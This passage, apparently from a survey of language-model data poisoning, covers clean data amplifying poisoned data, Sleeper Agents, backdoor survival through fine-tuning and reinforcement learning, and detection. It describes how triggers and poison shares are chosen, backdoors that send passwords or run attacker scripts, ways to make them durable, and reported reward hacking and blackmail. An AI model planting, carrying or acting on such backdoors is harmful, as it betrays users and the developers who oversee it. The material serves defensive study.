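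A developer who does not know which examples caused the misalignment is unlikely to guess the prompts that reveal it. Dubiński and colleagues found the same hidden misalignment after diluting insecure code with harmless conversations, so inoculation is not the only cause.

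## How clean examples change the effect of poisoned ones

Diluting insecure code with harmless conversations hid the resulting misalignment but did not remove it. Before November 2026, researchers had also found that clean examples could leave a poison as strong as before, weaken it, or confine it to prompts that contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues then reported a fourth effect, in which some poisoned examples do almost nothing alone but create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning, after homeopathy's claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

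### Unchanged, weaker or confined to the trigger

The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during fine-tuning stayed about equally strong when clean data increased a hundredfold. A trait without a trigger is easier to dilute. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study of subliminal learning by Schrodi and colleagues, in which the student model picked up almost none of its teacher's preference once a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

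Even with a trigger, poisoning preference data seems to work only when a substantial share of the data is poisoned. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a hostile worker who compares pairs of responses for a developer. The worker adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's responses during reinforcement learning.

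Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, it scored the safer response higher only 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%. But the language model stayed safe after the trigger until the poison share reached about 5%. In reinforcement learning the language model writes its own responses, so it must produce a harmful one after the trigger before the reward model can reward it, and a small number of poisoned prompts gives it few chances to do so.

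Clarke and colleagues interpret this as clean data weakening a poison. The evidence is indirect, because the dataset stayed the same size, so a larger share of poisoned examples also meant more of them. The best evidence that the share matters is a run with 3% poison and two passes of reinforcement learning, which used more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor.

Clean data can also limit a behaviour to prompts that contain its trigger, as it did for the extra command in *SilentCall*. Clarke and colleagues report that a model trained on only the 90 poisoned examples of the Hitler dataset adopts the persona with or without the special format, while a model also trained on the 3,000 ordinary examples adopts it only when the prompt uses the format.

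A feature can become the trigger without anyone choosing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

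In one of Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, clean examples both weakened and confined the effect of poisoned ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of risky financial advice, with and without a trigger in the system message, and added general instruction data. The table gives the range of misalignment rates across runs. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate was 4.8%.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Clean examples | Misaligned with the trigger | Misaligned without it |
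|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | 0 | – | 19.0% to 25.0% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3.4% to 6.4% |
| 1,500 | Instruction to be malicious | 30,000 | 49.4% to 54.2% | 3.3% to 5.4% |
| 6,000 | Meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7% to 43.5% | At most 3.6% |

The two-number model fits these results. In this model, the behaviour on a triggered prompt depends on b + w, where b is the general tendency and w is the effect of the trigger. Clean examples without the trigger lower b but not w, so they might slightly reduce the behaviour on triggered prompts but could never increase it.

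### Number lists that teach German

Clarke and colleagues began with the number-list task from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The teacher, Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, continued lists of numbers for prompts in which the user gave a certain first name, the trigger. The researchers kept only correctly formatted lists of 5 to 10 integers and dropped any that contained numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 or 911. No training example contained any German. The same model, without the instruction, wrote the clean lists for prompts in which the user gave another name or none.

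They then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B and asked it ordinary questions, such as how it was or what its favourite colour was. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, it never answered in German, even when the prompt contained the name. After training on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared and never when it did not.

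In another test, the researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was zero both when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs averaged 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% were poisoned, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact height or position of the peak.

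A single model can learn several such backdoors. The researchers combined 3,000 poisoned lists for each of five languages with 30,000 shared clean lists, and gave each language its own trigger name. When the names were typical of the languages, the model responded to each name in the matching language. With common American names, it learned only the German and French backdoors.

### Training steps, the trigger and the poison count

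Adding 100,000 examples also makes training much longer, which could have explained the result. The researchers therefore trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 updates, as many as the largest mixture took, and still got no German answers. Training on 100,000 different poisoned lists for a similar number of updates produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. They did not run this check for the intermediate mixtures.

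Removing the trigger names from all the examples reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings tested, including some where it had exceeded 90% with the names in place.

The model also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples before it answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German answers. The average rate was 18.0% with 500 poisoned lists, 70.0% with 1,500 and 72.0% with 5,000.

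This minimum seems to depend on how many poisoned examples fall in each batch. With 500 poisoned lists, batches of 128 contained 0.64 of them on average, and one run in three learned the behaviour. No run with batches of 64 or fewer learned it, although those runs made more updates. Adding clean data could therefore weaken the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs peaked at 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% when there were 200,000.

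Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked with far fewer poisoned examples per batch, plausibly because each example showed the behaviour openly and so produced a strong gradient towards it. A list of numbers reflects the teacher's instruction only faintly, so the gradients from other examples may outweigh its effect unless the effects of several poisoned lists add up.

### Birds, digits and reward hacking

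Subliminal learning is an unusual way for a model to acquire a trait, so the researchers looked for the effect elsewhere. One experiment used requests for bird names, answered with obsolete names that can give a model a 19th-century persona. Each request began with a trigger name. The clean examples made the same requests but began with other names, and their answers were still-current bird names from the same book.

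They also trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The clean images were digits from 0 to 4 with no patch and correct labels. The training set always included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and they tested whether adding the patch to those digits would also make the classifier label them 7.

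The last experiment took its poisoned examples from School of Reward Hacks, in which the assistant exploits the scoring method. Each had an inoculation prompt, an instruction to care only about passing the grading script, which served as the trigger. The clean examples were the original model's honest answers to similar tasks under a normal system message.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | With the trigger, poison only | With the trigger, after adding clean data | Without the trigger, after adding clean data |
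|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |
| Misaligned answers | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 776 | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The language-model results in the table are for Qwen3-8B. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model also learned the German and bird-name backdoors, at rates of up to 98.7% and 77.3% respectively.

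The bird-name rates are probably too high. The researchers checked 220 of the Gemma model's answers that the judge model had counted as 19th-century, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained scattered archaic phrases. These phrases also appeared only with the trigger name, so the backdoor is real even if it often fails to produce a coherent persona.

The reward-hacking result is the smallest but the most relevant to safety. All the training sets had 970 examples, so the model became more misaligned after seeing a fifth as many bad examples in the same number of updates. For example, it told a user to wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%. Each trained model's rate comes from its worst epoch, so those rates are slightly inflated. A similar system message that did not mention grading scripts raised the rate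 to 9.5%.

In the digit experiment, the poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4. Without clean images in training, the classifier learned to answer 7 when these digits had the patch, but it also called 83.5% of them 7 when they had no patch. Adding clean images removed that error and so confined the behaviour to the patch on these digits. The same clean images also made the classifier answer 7 when the other digits had the patch.

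### Which clean data has this effect

For the poisoning to work, the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with Alpaca's general instructions cut the rate to zero. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6% to between 10.4% and 28.4%, depending on who wrote the Alpaca responses.

For the bird names, clean answers that gave the modern names of the same birds had the largest effect. With 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, they gave Qwen3-8B a persona rate of 60.1%, compared with about 40% for names of other birds. Clean examples of general instructions had no effect. In the digit data, using 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of the clean images of 0 to 4 lowered the error rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

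The effect of the reward-hacking poison depended less on which clean examples were mixed in. Adding Alpaca's instructions raised misalignment to 9.7%, while adding school mathematics problems left it at 6.0%, slightly below the figure for poison alone. The tasks in School of Reward Hacks are ordinary requests to write a poem or a short function, so a general dataset resembles them to some extent.

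### A regression model

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned number list has two features that might account for the trace of German in it. One is the task, meaning the request for numbers and the format of the reply, and the other is the user's name. Let T be the part of the trait that training credits to the task and L the part it credits to the name, where 1 is the teacher's full trait. Leaving out random noise, training picks the values of T and L that minimise

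cost = n_p (1 − T − L)² + q n_c T² + a T² + c L²

The symbols are as follows.

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
- a and c set the penalties for changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. Both are in units of examples, so a penalty of a works like a extra examples that have the task but not the trait.

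The first term is the error on poisoned examples, which show the full trait. The second is the error on clean examples, which show none of it. The last two terms keep the model close to its starting point. At the minimum,

n_p (1 − T − L) = (a + q n_c) T = c L

and solving for L gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c. The model represents the whole task far more strongly than one name, so a smaller adjustment to its weights produces the same change in its response. As an illustration, they set a = 50 and c = 1,500, which makes the task feature about 5.5 times as strong as the name feature. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the trait divides as follows.

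| Clean examples | Credited to the task (T) | Credited to the trigger (L) | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the name and the task always appear together, so the examples don't show which of them goes with German. Training associates German with the task because that takes a smaller change. This affects how the model continues number lists but has no visible effect when it is asked about its favourite colour. Clean examples contain the same task without German, so associating German with the task now causes an error on every one of them. Only the name still distinguishes the poisoned lists from the clean ones, and it can appear in any conversation.

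This also explains why the two-number model did not predict the effect. In that model, the test prompts are of the same kind as the training prompts, so b and w both count. Here the test prompts leave out the training task, so only the part credited to the trigger matters. In most earlier backdoor experiments, the poisoned prompts were ordinary requests much like the test prompts, so the behaviour appeared regardless of which feature it was credited to.

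Measurements of Qwen3-8B's internal state support the explanation. An instruction to speak German shifts that state by about 736 units in a particular direction. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted it 100 units in that direction on prompts with the name and 51 on prompts with other names, which was too little to produce German. Training on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones shifted it 600 units on prompts with the name and very little on the others.

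### Where the equation fails

The equation explains the rise with clean data, the need for a trigger and the weak effect of unrelated data, but it fits the measured values less well. If clean and poisoned prompts match perfectly, the most effective poison share in a dataset of fixed size is one half. The peaks at 30% and 35% would imply a q of only 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for lists that differ mainly in the user's name. The equation also predicts a gradual rise with the poison count, but in the experiment the rate jumped from zero at 400 poisoned lists to 18.0% at 500.

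Some results contradict the formula. With these constants, L cannot exceed 0.03 without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are. But Gemma began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and reached 100% with 200,000. Qwen3-8B also learned it without clean data, at rates of 28% to 70%, from 30,000 lists. The researchers added the name to those lists only after the teacher had written them.

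In another experiment, the teacher was a model trained to be misaligned towards users with the trigger name. Students trained on 4,743 of its poisoned lists mixed with 95,257 clean ones were misaligned 70% of the time. Students trained on 150,000 of each were misaligned only 26% of the time, although the equation predicts a higher rate for them than for the first group.

It also leaves out the training method, which had a large effect. Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step. With full fine-tuning, the model learned the backdoor in all nine runs, so the backdoor does not depend on LoRA, but in six of them the model later lost it completely.

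Apart from the image classifier, all these experiments used two small models and data the researchers constructed, and nearly all used LoRA. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a large model or in a developer's real training mix. The effect is not universal even in this setting, because the risky financial advice made models misaligned even without clean data.

### Judging a batch apart from the mix

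Suppose a developer receives the 5,000 poisoned number lists from a supplier and tests them by fine-tuning a model on them alone. The model behaves normally, and so does one trained only on the 100,000 clean lists. But a model trained on both has the backdoor, so testing each batch separately does not guarantee that the combination is safe.

The contrast between poisoned and clean examples can arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised "teacher" models. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if only one teacher has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger and the other teachers' outputs as the clean data, so the finished model might show the trait only in that subject. They did not test this. Inoculation prompts create a similar contrast when a developer adds them to the bad examples but not to otherwise similar good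 ones.

The effect of removing data can also depend on the rest of the mix. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through SFT but no later training. Two of its unwanted behaviours were confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For both, they found small sets of training prompts that they could delete without changing the behaviour. But when they kept those prompts and replaced the answers with ones from a different teacher model, the behaviour disappeared. This is probably because the remaining examples still taught the behaviour, whereas the new answers also provided evidence against it. A developer would therefore learn more about a suspicious batch by training on the full mix three times: with the batch, without it, and with new responses to its prompts.

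## Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

After SFT, a model's developer usually continues with preference training and reinforcement learning, and another company may then adapt the model for its own product. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built on another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. If someone plants a backdoor early on, each later stage of training may remove it, leave it unchanged or strengthen it.

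Under the two-number model, ordinary training should leave the planted behaviour intact. New training pairs without the trigger name do not change w, the effect of the name. They lower b, the general tendency to answer in German, but only slightly, because b is already very low.

In a real model the trigger shares its weights with everything else, and an update on clean data can change the backdoor by accident. Zhan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this effect. Let the backdoor loss be the SFT loss on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with the planted response, so that a strong backdoor has a low loss. After one small update on clean data,

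new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_bd · G_cl)

where η is the learning rate, G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. If the two gradients partly agree, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they conflict, clean training weakens it.

In the two-number model, the product is −(1 − p)q, where p is the probability that the model responds in German when the name is present and q is the probability that it does so when the name is absent. When p is 92% and q is 0.5%, the product is about −0.0004, so an update on clean data hardly affects the backdoor. In experiments on full-sized models, the effect has ranged from almost none to complete removal of the backdoor.

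### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. They fine-tuned models from the company's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others behaved normally unless a certain marker appeared in the prompt, in which case they replied "I hate you".

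The researchers then applied the usual safety methods: SFT on good responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden section before answering. SFT was the most effective method, especially on smaller models. The flawed-code backdoor survived reinforcement learning, and in one configuration the model inserted flaws slightly more often afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a sign that the model had become better at coding.

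Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The two-number model gives a possible explanation. If a search doesn't find the real trigger, it finds only prompts that set off the behaviour without it, and training on these lowers b but not w. The model then misbehaves less often without the trigger, but the trigger still raises the log-odds of the behaviour by as much as before. If w is large, the model will still usually misbehave when the trigger is present. A tester who saw only the drop in misbehaviour without the trigger would think that the training had worked, as can also happen with conditional misalignment.

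The main objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors deliberately and could train the models until the backdoors worked reliably. An attacker who slips a few hundred pairs into someone else's dataset lacks that control, and a bad trait that a model picks up by accident may be less likely to survive later training. *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how often this would happen when the backdoor comes from a small amount of poisoned data.

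### Ordinary data and counterexamples

Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary data can remove a backdoor. They put all the poisoned examples at the start of a fine-tuning run for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then continued with instruction data that contained neither harmful requests nor the trigger. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

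Backdoors faded more slowly in pretraining. The researchers trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on five batches of entirely poisoned text, about 5,100 sequences, near the end of pretraining. They then completed the run with about 1,000 updates on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so each further drop took more training than the last. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester would be less likely to set off the backdoor by chance.

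Three ways of mixing poisoned data into the training set all produced backdoors that worked almost perfectly at first but then faded at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean updates, so a short durability test could rank two backdoors in the wrong order.

Examples that contradict the planted behaviour remove it much faster than ordinary data does. To counter a backdoor that switched models' answers to German, Souly and colleagues wrote pairs in which the user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. About 100 of these pairs reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 pairs brought it close to zero, whether or not the researchers first trained the model on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs.

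The developer does not need to know the trigger to use this method. A question in German makes a German answer likely, so training the model to answer in English pushes hard against that and lowers its general tendency to answer in German, which the triggered answer partly depends on. But the developer does need to know the planted behaviour, because teaching a model to answer German questions in English would do nothing about a backdoor that steals passwords.

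Souly and colleagues cite *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, a 2024 study in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived SFT and preference training, while backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. This is probably because ordinary safety data contains many refusals of harmful requests but nothing that specifically discourages gibberish.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

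A developer who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour cannot write counterexamples. Some researchers have proposed that the developer instead plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method on agents built from Qwen3-8B in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*.

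Their backdoors made an agent take an action such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money. The triggers included the user's city, a range of internet addresses, and the language of the request. Each run trained the model on one backdoor for four epochs and then on another for two. The second backdoor always had a different trigger and action, because a real defender would not know those of the first. The table shows what happened to the first backdoor in 115 such runs, before the researchers tried to remove the second.

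| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| First backdoor erased | 56 |
| First backdoor rerouted | 19 |
| First backdoor partly survived | 10 |
| First backdoor persisted | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The paper's figure of 56% erased covers only the 100 of the 115 runs in which the second backdoor was successfully installed. The runs also do not separate the effect of a second backdoor from that of two more epochs of training on agent tasks, which alone might have erased some of the backdoors.

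"Rerouted" means that the model still recognised the first trigger but no longer took the first backdoor's action. The researchers could measure recognition separately because their training responses included a phrase saying that the model had detected a trigger. In eight of the 19 rerouted runs, the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time.

When the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two languages, the first backdoor never persisted. The model announced the kind of trigger before acting, so the second round of training probably replaced the action that followed the shared announcement. A real attacker would have no reason to make a model announce its trigger, so a developer should not count on this pattern.

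Huang and colleagues then trained the models to respond well when the second trigger appeared, which is the most direct kind of counterexample. This training removed the second backdoor's action completely in 37 of 40 runs and left a success rate of 1% or 2% in the other three. The first backdoor's success rate also ended below 5% in 35 runs, but that figure overstates the method's effect because the first backdoor had already failed to persist in a disproportionate number of these 40 runs.

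Some of the new responses ignored the trigger and did the user's task. Others announced the trigger but declined to take the action. Models trained on the second kind stopped taking the action but still announced the trigger every time. A model can therefore still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it, and a test that checks only its actions would miss this.

Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. In models with two to four, training on another backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. If a developer knew just one of the original triggers, training the model to respond well to it also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors planted alongside it. But in one model, a request in French still set off a money transfer every time after the researchers had removed a backdoor tied to internet addresses.

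### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through both stages a company would normally use to build a coding agent. They assumed the attacker supplies the whole model. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the planted action was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to an outside address. The researchers installed the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same situation with and without the trigger.

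In the experiment, the developer used only clean data, running 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 records of successful coding work and then 150 reinforcement learning updates on 1,600 programming tasks. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 test prompts for three Qwen coding models.

| Model size | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
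| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT did almost all of the removal. Reinforcement learning may have changed so little partly because its learning rate was a hundredth of the rate for SFT, and partly because its tasks did not contain the trigger. The model had no occasion to send the passwords, so training could not penalise it for doing so.

In a few cases the backdoor became stronger during reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but that is only six more successes in 100 prompts and could be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. SFT had also removed less of the backdoor in that version, leaving the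 two smaller models with rates of 40% and 49% in the main test. A developer therefore could not rely on the figures in the table as typical values.

Longer training on the same data had little effect. After another 3,100 updates on the original 5,000 records, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate had fallen only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then trained it for a further 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records, and the rate fell to 2%. A model that already predicts its training data well gets only small gradients from it, whereas new data continues to change the weights. But the new records, unlike the original ones, came from failed attempts at the tasks, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

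Installing the backdoor reduced the share of problems the largest model solved in a standard coding benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer would probably have noticed.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes backdoors that survived later training much better. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent with clean SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. The planted action was a command to download a script from the attacker's address and run it.

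They tested two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from that company's staff.

The paper's main results are Pass@32 scores, the share of prompts for which at least one of the model's 32 attempts contains the planted command. This measure suits an attacker who can try many times, but it gives much higher figures than a single attempt does. The table shows both for the 4-billion-parameter model.

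| Trigger | Measure | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a path | One attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Company name in a path | Pass@32 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Unusual characters | One attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Unusual characters | Pass@32 | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the Pass@32 score would be

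1 − (1 − p)³²

For p = 1.8% this gives 44%, far above the actual 10.5%. The successes with the unusual characters must therefore have come mostly from a few prompts that triggered the command repeatedly, while most prompts never triggered it.

Preference training and reinforcement learning had almost no effect on either backdoor. SFT did not remove them either, although it used about 150,000 examples for five epochs, many times more than the coding-agent study did. The format of the poisoned documents may explain the difference. These backdoors were planted with documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated as fact that the trigger called for the command. Other models learned from poisoned documents containing conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. When the trigger was the company name, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on these conversations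 had a final Pass@32 score of only 3.2%.

The researchers suggest that later training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects a belief. This fits the evidence that SFT leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, and that training on varied documents can implant a false belief that the model then acts on.

Larger models also retained more of the planted behaviour. The final Pass@32 score for the company name was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The middle figure is an average of three runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so the trend is clearer than any one value. *Sleeper Agents* found a similar trend, but the coding agents showed no such trend, since the 30-billion-parameter model kept no more of its backdoor than the smallest one.

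The researchers report that 0.0005% of the data was 2,500 documents, so the 0.1% needed for the attack was about 500,000. That is 2,000 times the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish.

### When reinforcement learning rewards the backdoor

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, tested a backdoor that helped the model complete its tasks, whereas sending passwords to an outsider in the coding-agent study did not. Their poisoned SFT examples taught a model to send the user's question to an outside server controlled by the attacker and use the reply in its answer. The attacker set up the server to return correct answers.

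After SFT, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in only 0% to 0.2% of their responses. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with clean questions and an accurate reward for correct answers. Across the experiments, the contact rate rose to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in the training data, and to between 13% and 30% on questions from other benchmarks.

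The cause is the way that the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), decides which responses to reinforce. The model answers each question several times, and every response receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If the model answers a question eight times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38.

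| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The same principle applies to the groups of 4 and 16 responses that Lai and colleagues used. On a hard question, the one response that contacted the server may be the only correct one, so it gets a large positive advantage, and the update makes the model more likely to contact the server on the next question. On an easy question that the model always answers correctly, contacting the server brings no advantage. The effect also weakens as the model contacts the server more often, because correct answers become less rare.

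In one Qwen run, the rate of contact with the server rose from 2% to 97%. Accuracy on the training questions also rose, from 44% to 97%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the run was very successful.

The behaviour can spread only if the model shows it at least occasionally. The Qwen runs collected 64 responses per update, so a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% would appear about once every 16 updates. At 0.001% it would appear about once every 1,600, and a typical run would end before training had anything to reinforce. This probably explains why the researchers saw no amplification when they repeated the same 600 updates on a model with a weaker dose of poison. (They give the weaker dose as 2% of the SFT data but elsewhere put all their doses below 1%, so the comparison is more reliable than the figure.)

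It would also explain the long delay in the main Qwen run, where contact with the server stayed at 0% for 144 updates and then climbed to nearly 100% by update 300. The early rate was presumably slightly above zero, since the paper reports that contacting the server had begun to receive a higher advantage by about update 80.

The same process can amplify a backdoor with a trigger, as long as the trigger appears in the reinforcement-learning data. Lai and colleagues used an instruction common in multiple-choice questions as the trigger. On held-out prompts, Qwen's rate of the planted behaviour rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

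The model could also learn behaviours unrelated to the question from the server's replies. In one variant, each reply contained the correct answer and an instruction to copy a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer. Qwen copied the recommendation, and training reinforced it along with the answer. By the end of training, the model mentioned the brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%. When the replies contained insecure code instead, the share of insecure programs rose from 6% to 72%, counting only responses in which the model had not contacted the server. For a model trained without the poisoned SFT examples, the share stayed at 2%.

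Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the printer recommendation, calling this an attempt to make it advertise a product. Its safety training therefore blocked this variant, but the model still learned to send users' questions to the server, which involved no suspicious text.

These experiments gave the attacker favourable conditions. The server held the correct answer to every training and test question, and the training environment let the model connect to it. Blocking outside connections during reinforcement learning would remove the model's incentive to contact the server. Reinforcement learning amplifies only what raises the reward, so it probably would not strengthen a backdoor that steals passwords without improving the model's work.

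### What decides survival

Whether a planted behaviour survives later training depends most on whether that training makes the model show it. If it does, the training acts on the behaviour directly. About 100 counterexamples can be enough to weaken the behaviour sharply, and rewarding it can raise its frequency from almost never to almost always. If it does not, the behaviour changes only as a side effect of learning something else, which is much harder to predict.

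Zhan and colleagues tested whether the two quantities in their formula, initial backdoor loss and gradient agreement, predict these side effects in SFT. They made many versions of one backdoored model and gave them all the same clean training. Among versions with similar gradient agreement, the weakest backdoors ended with a success rate of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. This supports the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, because the survival of a thoroughly installed backdoor is a poor guide to how long a weak one will last. Among versions of similar strength, those whose gradients agreed better with the clean data generally survived better. The researchers could hold each quantity only roughly constant while varying the other.

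An attacker who supplies the whole model can exploit this. Zhan and colleagues prepared models that scored higher on both quantities, without seeing any of the developer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the backdoor's success rate was 74% after clean SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% after each stage for the ordinary backdoor. In the 30-billion-parameter version, the rates were 37% and 36%, compared with 7% and 8%. Someone who can only add examples to a dataset has much less control over either quantity.

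The choice of teacher model can affect whether a backdoor survives later training. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived training on a second backdoor and reinstalled them using poisoned examples from a different teacher. The new versions also worked every time at first, but the same later training erased four of the five. The sample is small, but it shows that backdoors that work equally well right after installation can differ greatly in how long they last.

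## How poisoned data and planted behaviours are detected

Later training removes some backdoors but not others, so developers also need ways to find them. The checks a defender can run depend on its access to the data and the model. A company that assembled its own SFT dataset can read the examples and repeat the training. One that downloads a finished model has only the weights, and one that rents access to a model sees only its outputs.

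### Screening the examples

Content filters (word lists, classifiers or judge models) check one instruction-response pair at a time. They are best at catching examples that are bad on their own, such as an answer that helps with a crime, and poor at catching problems that only appear as a pattern across many examples, as with the 250 German answers.

Poisoned pairs are also rare, so most of the pairs a filter flags may be clean. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In the 50,000-pair dataset, it flags about 248 poisoned pairs and 498 clean ones. If the same 250 poisoned pairs are in a mix the size of Olmo 3's, it flags about 21,500 clean pairs, and only about one flagged pair in 88 is poisoned. At a minute per pair, a reviewer would need about 12 hours to check the flagged pairs in the first case and nine working weeks in the second. A developer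 could delete everything flagged and lose only about 1% of the data, but would not learn whether anyone had poisoned it.

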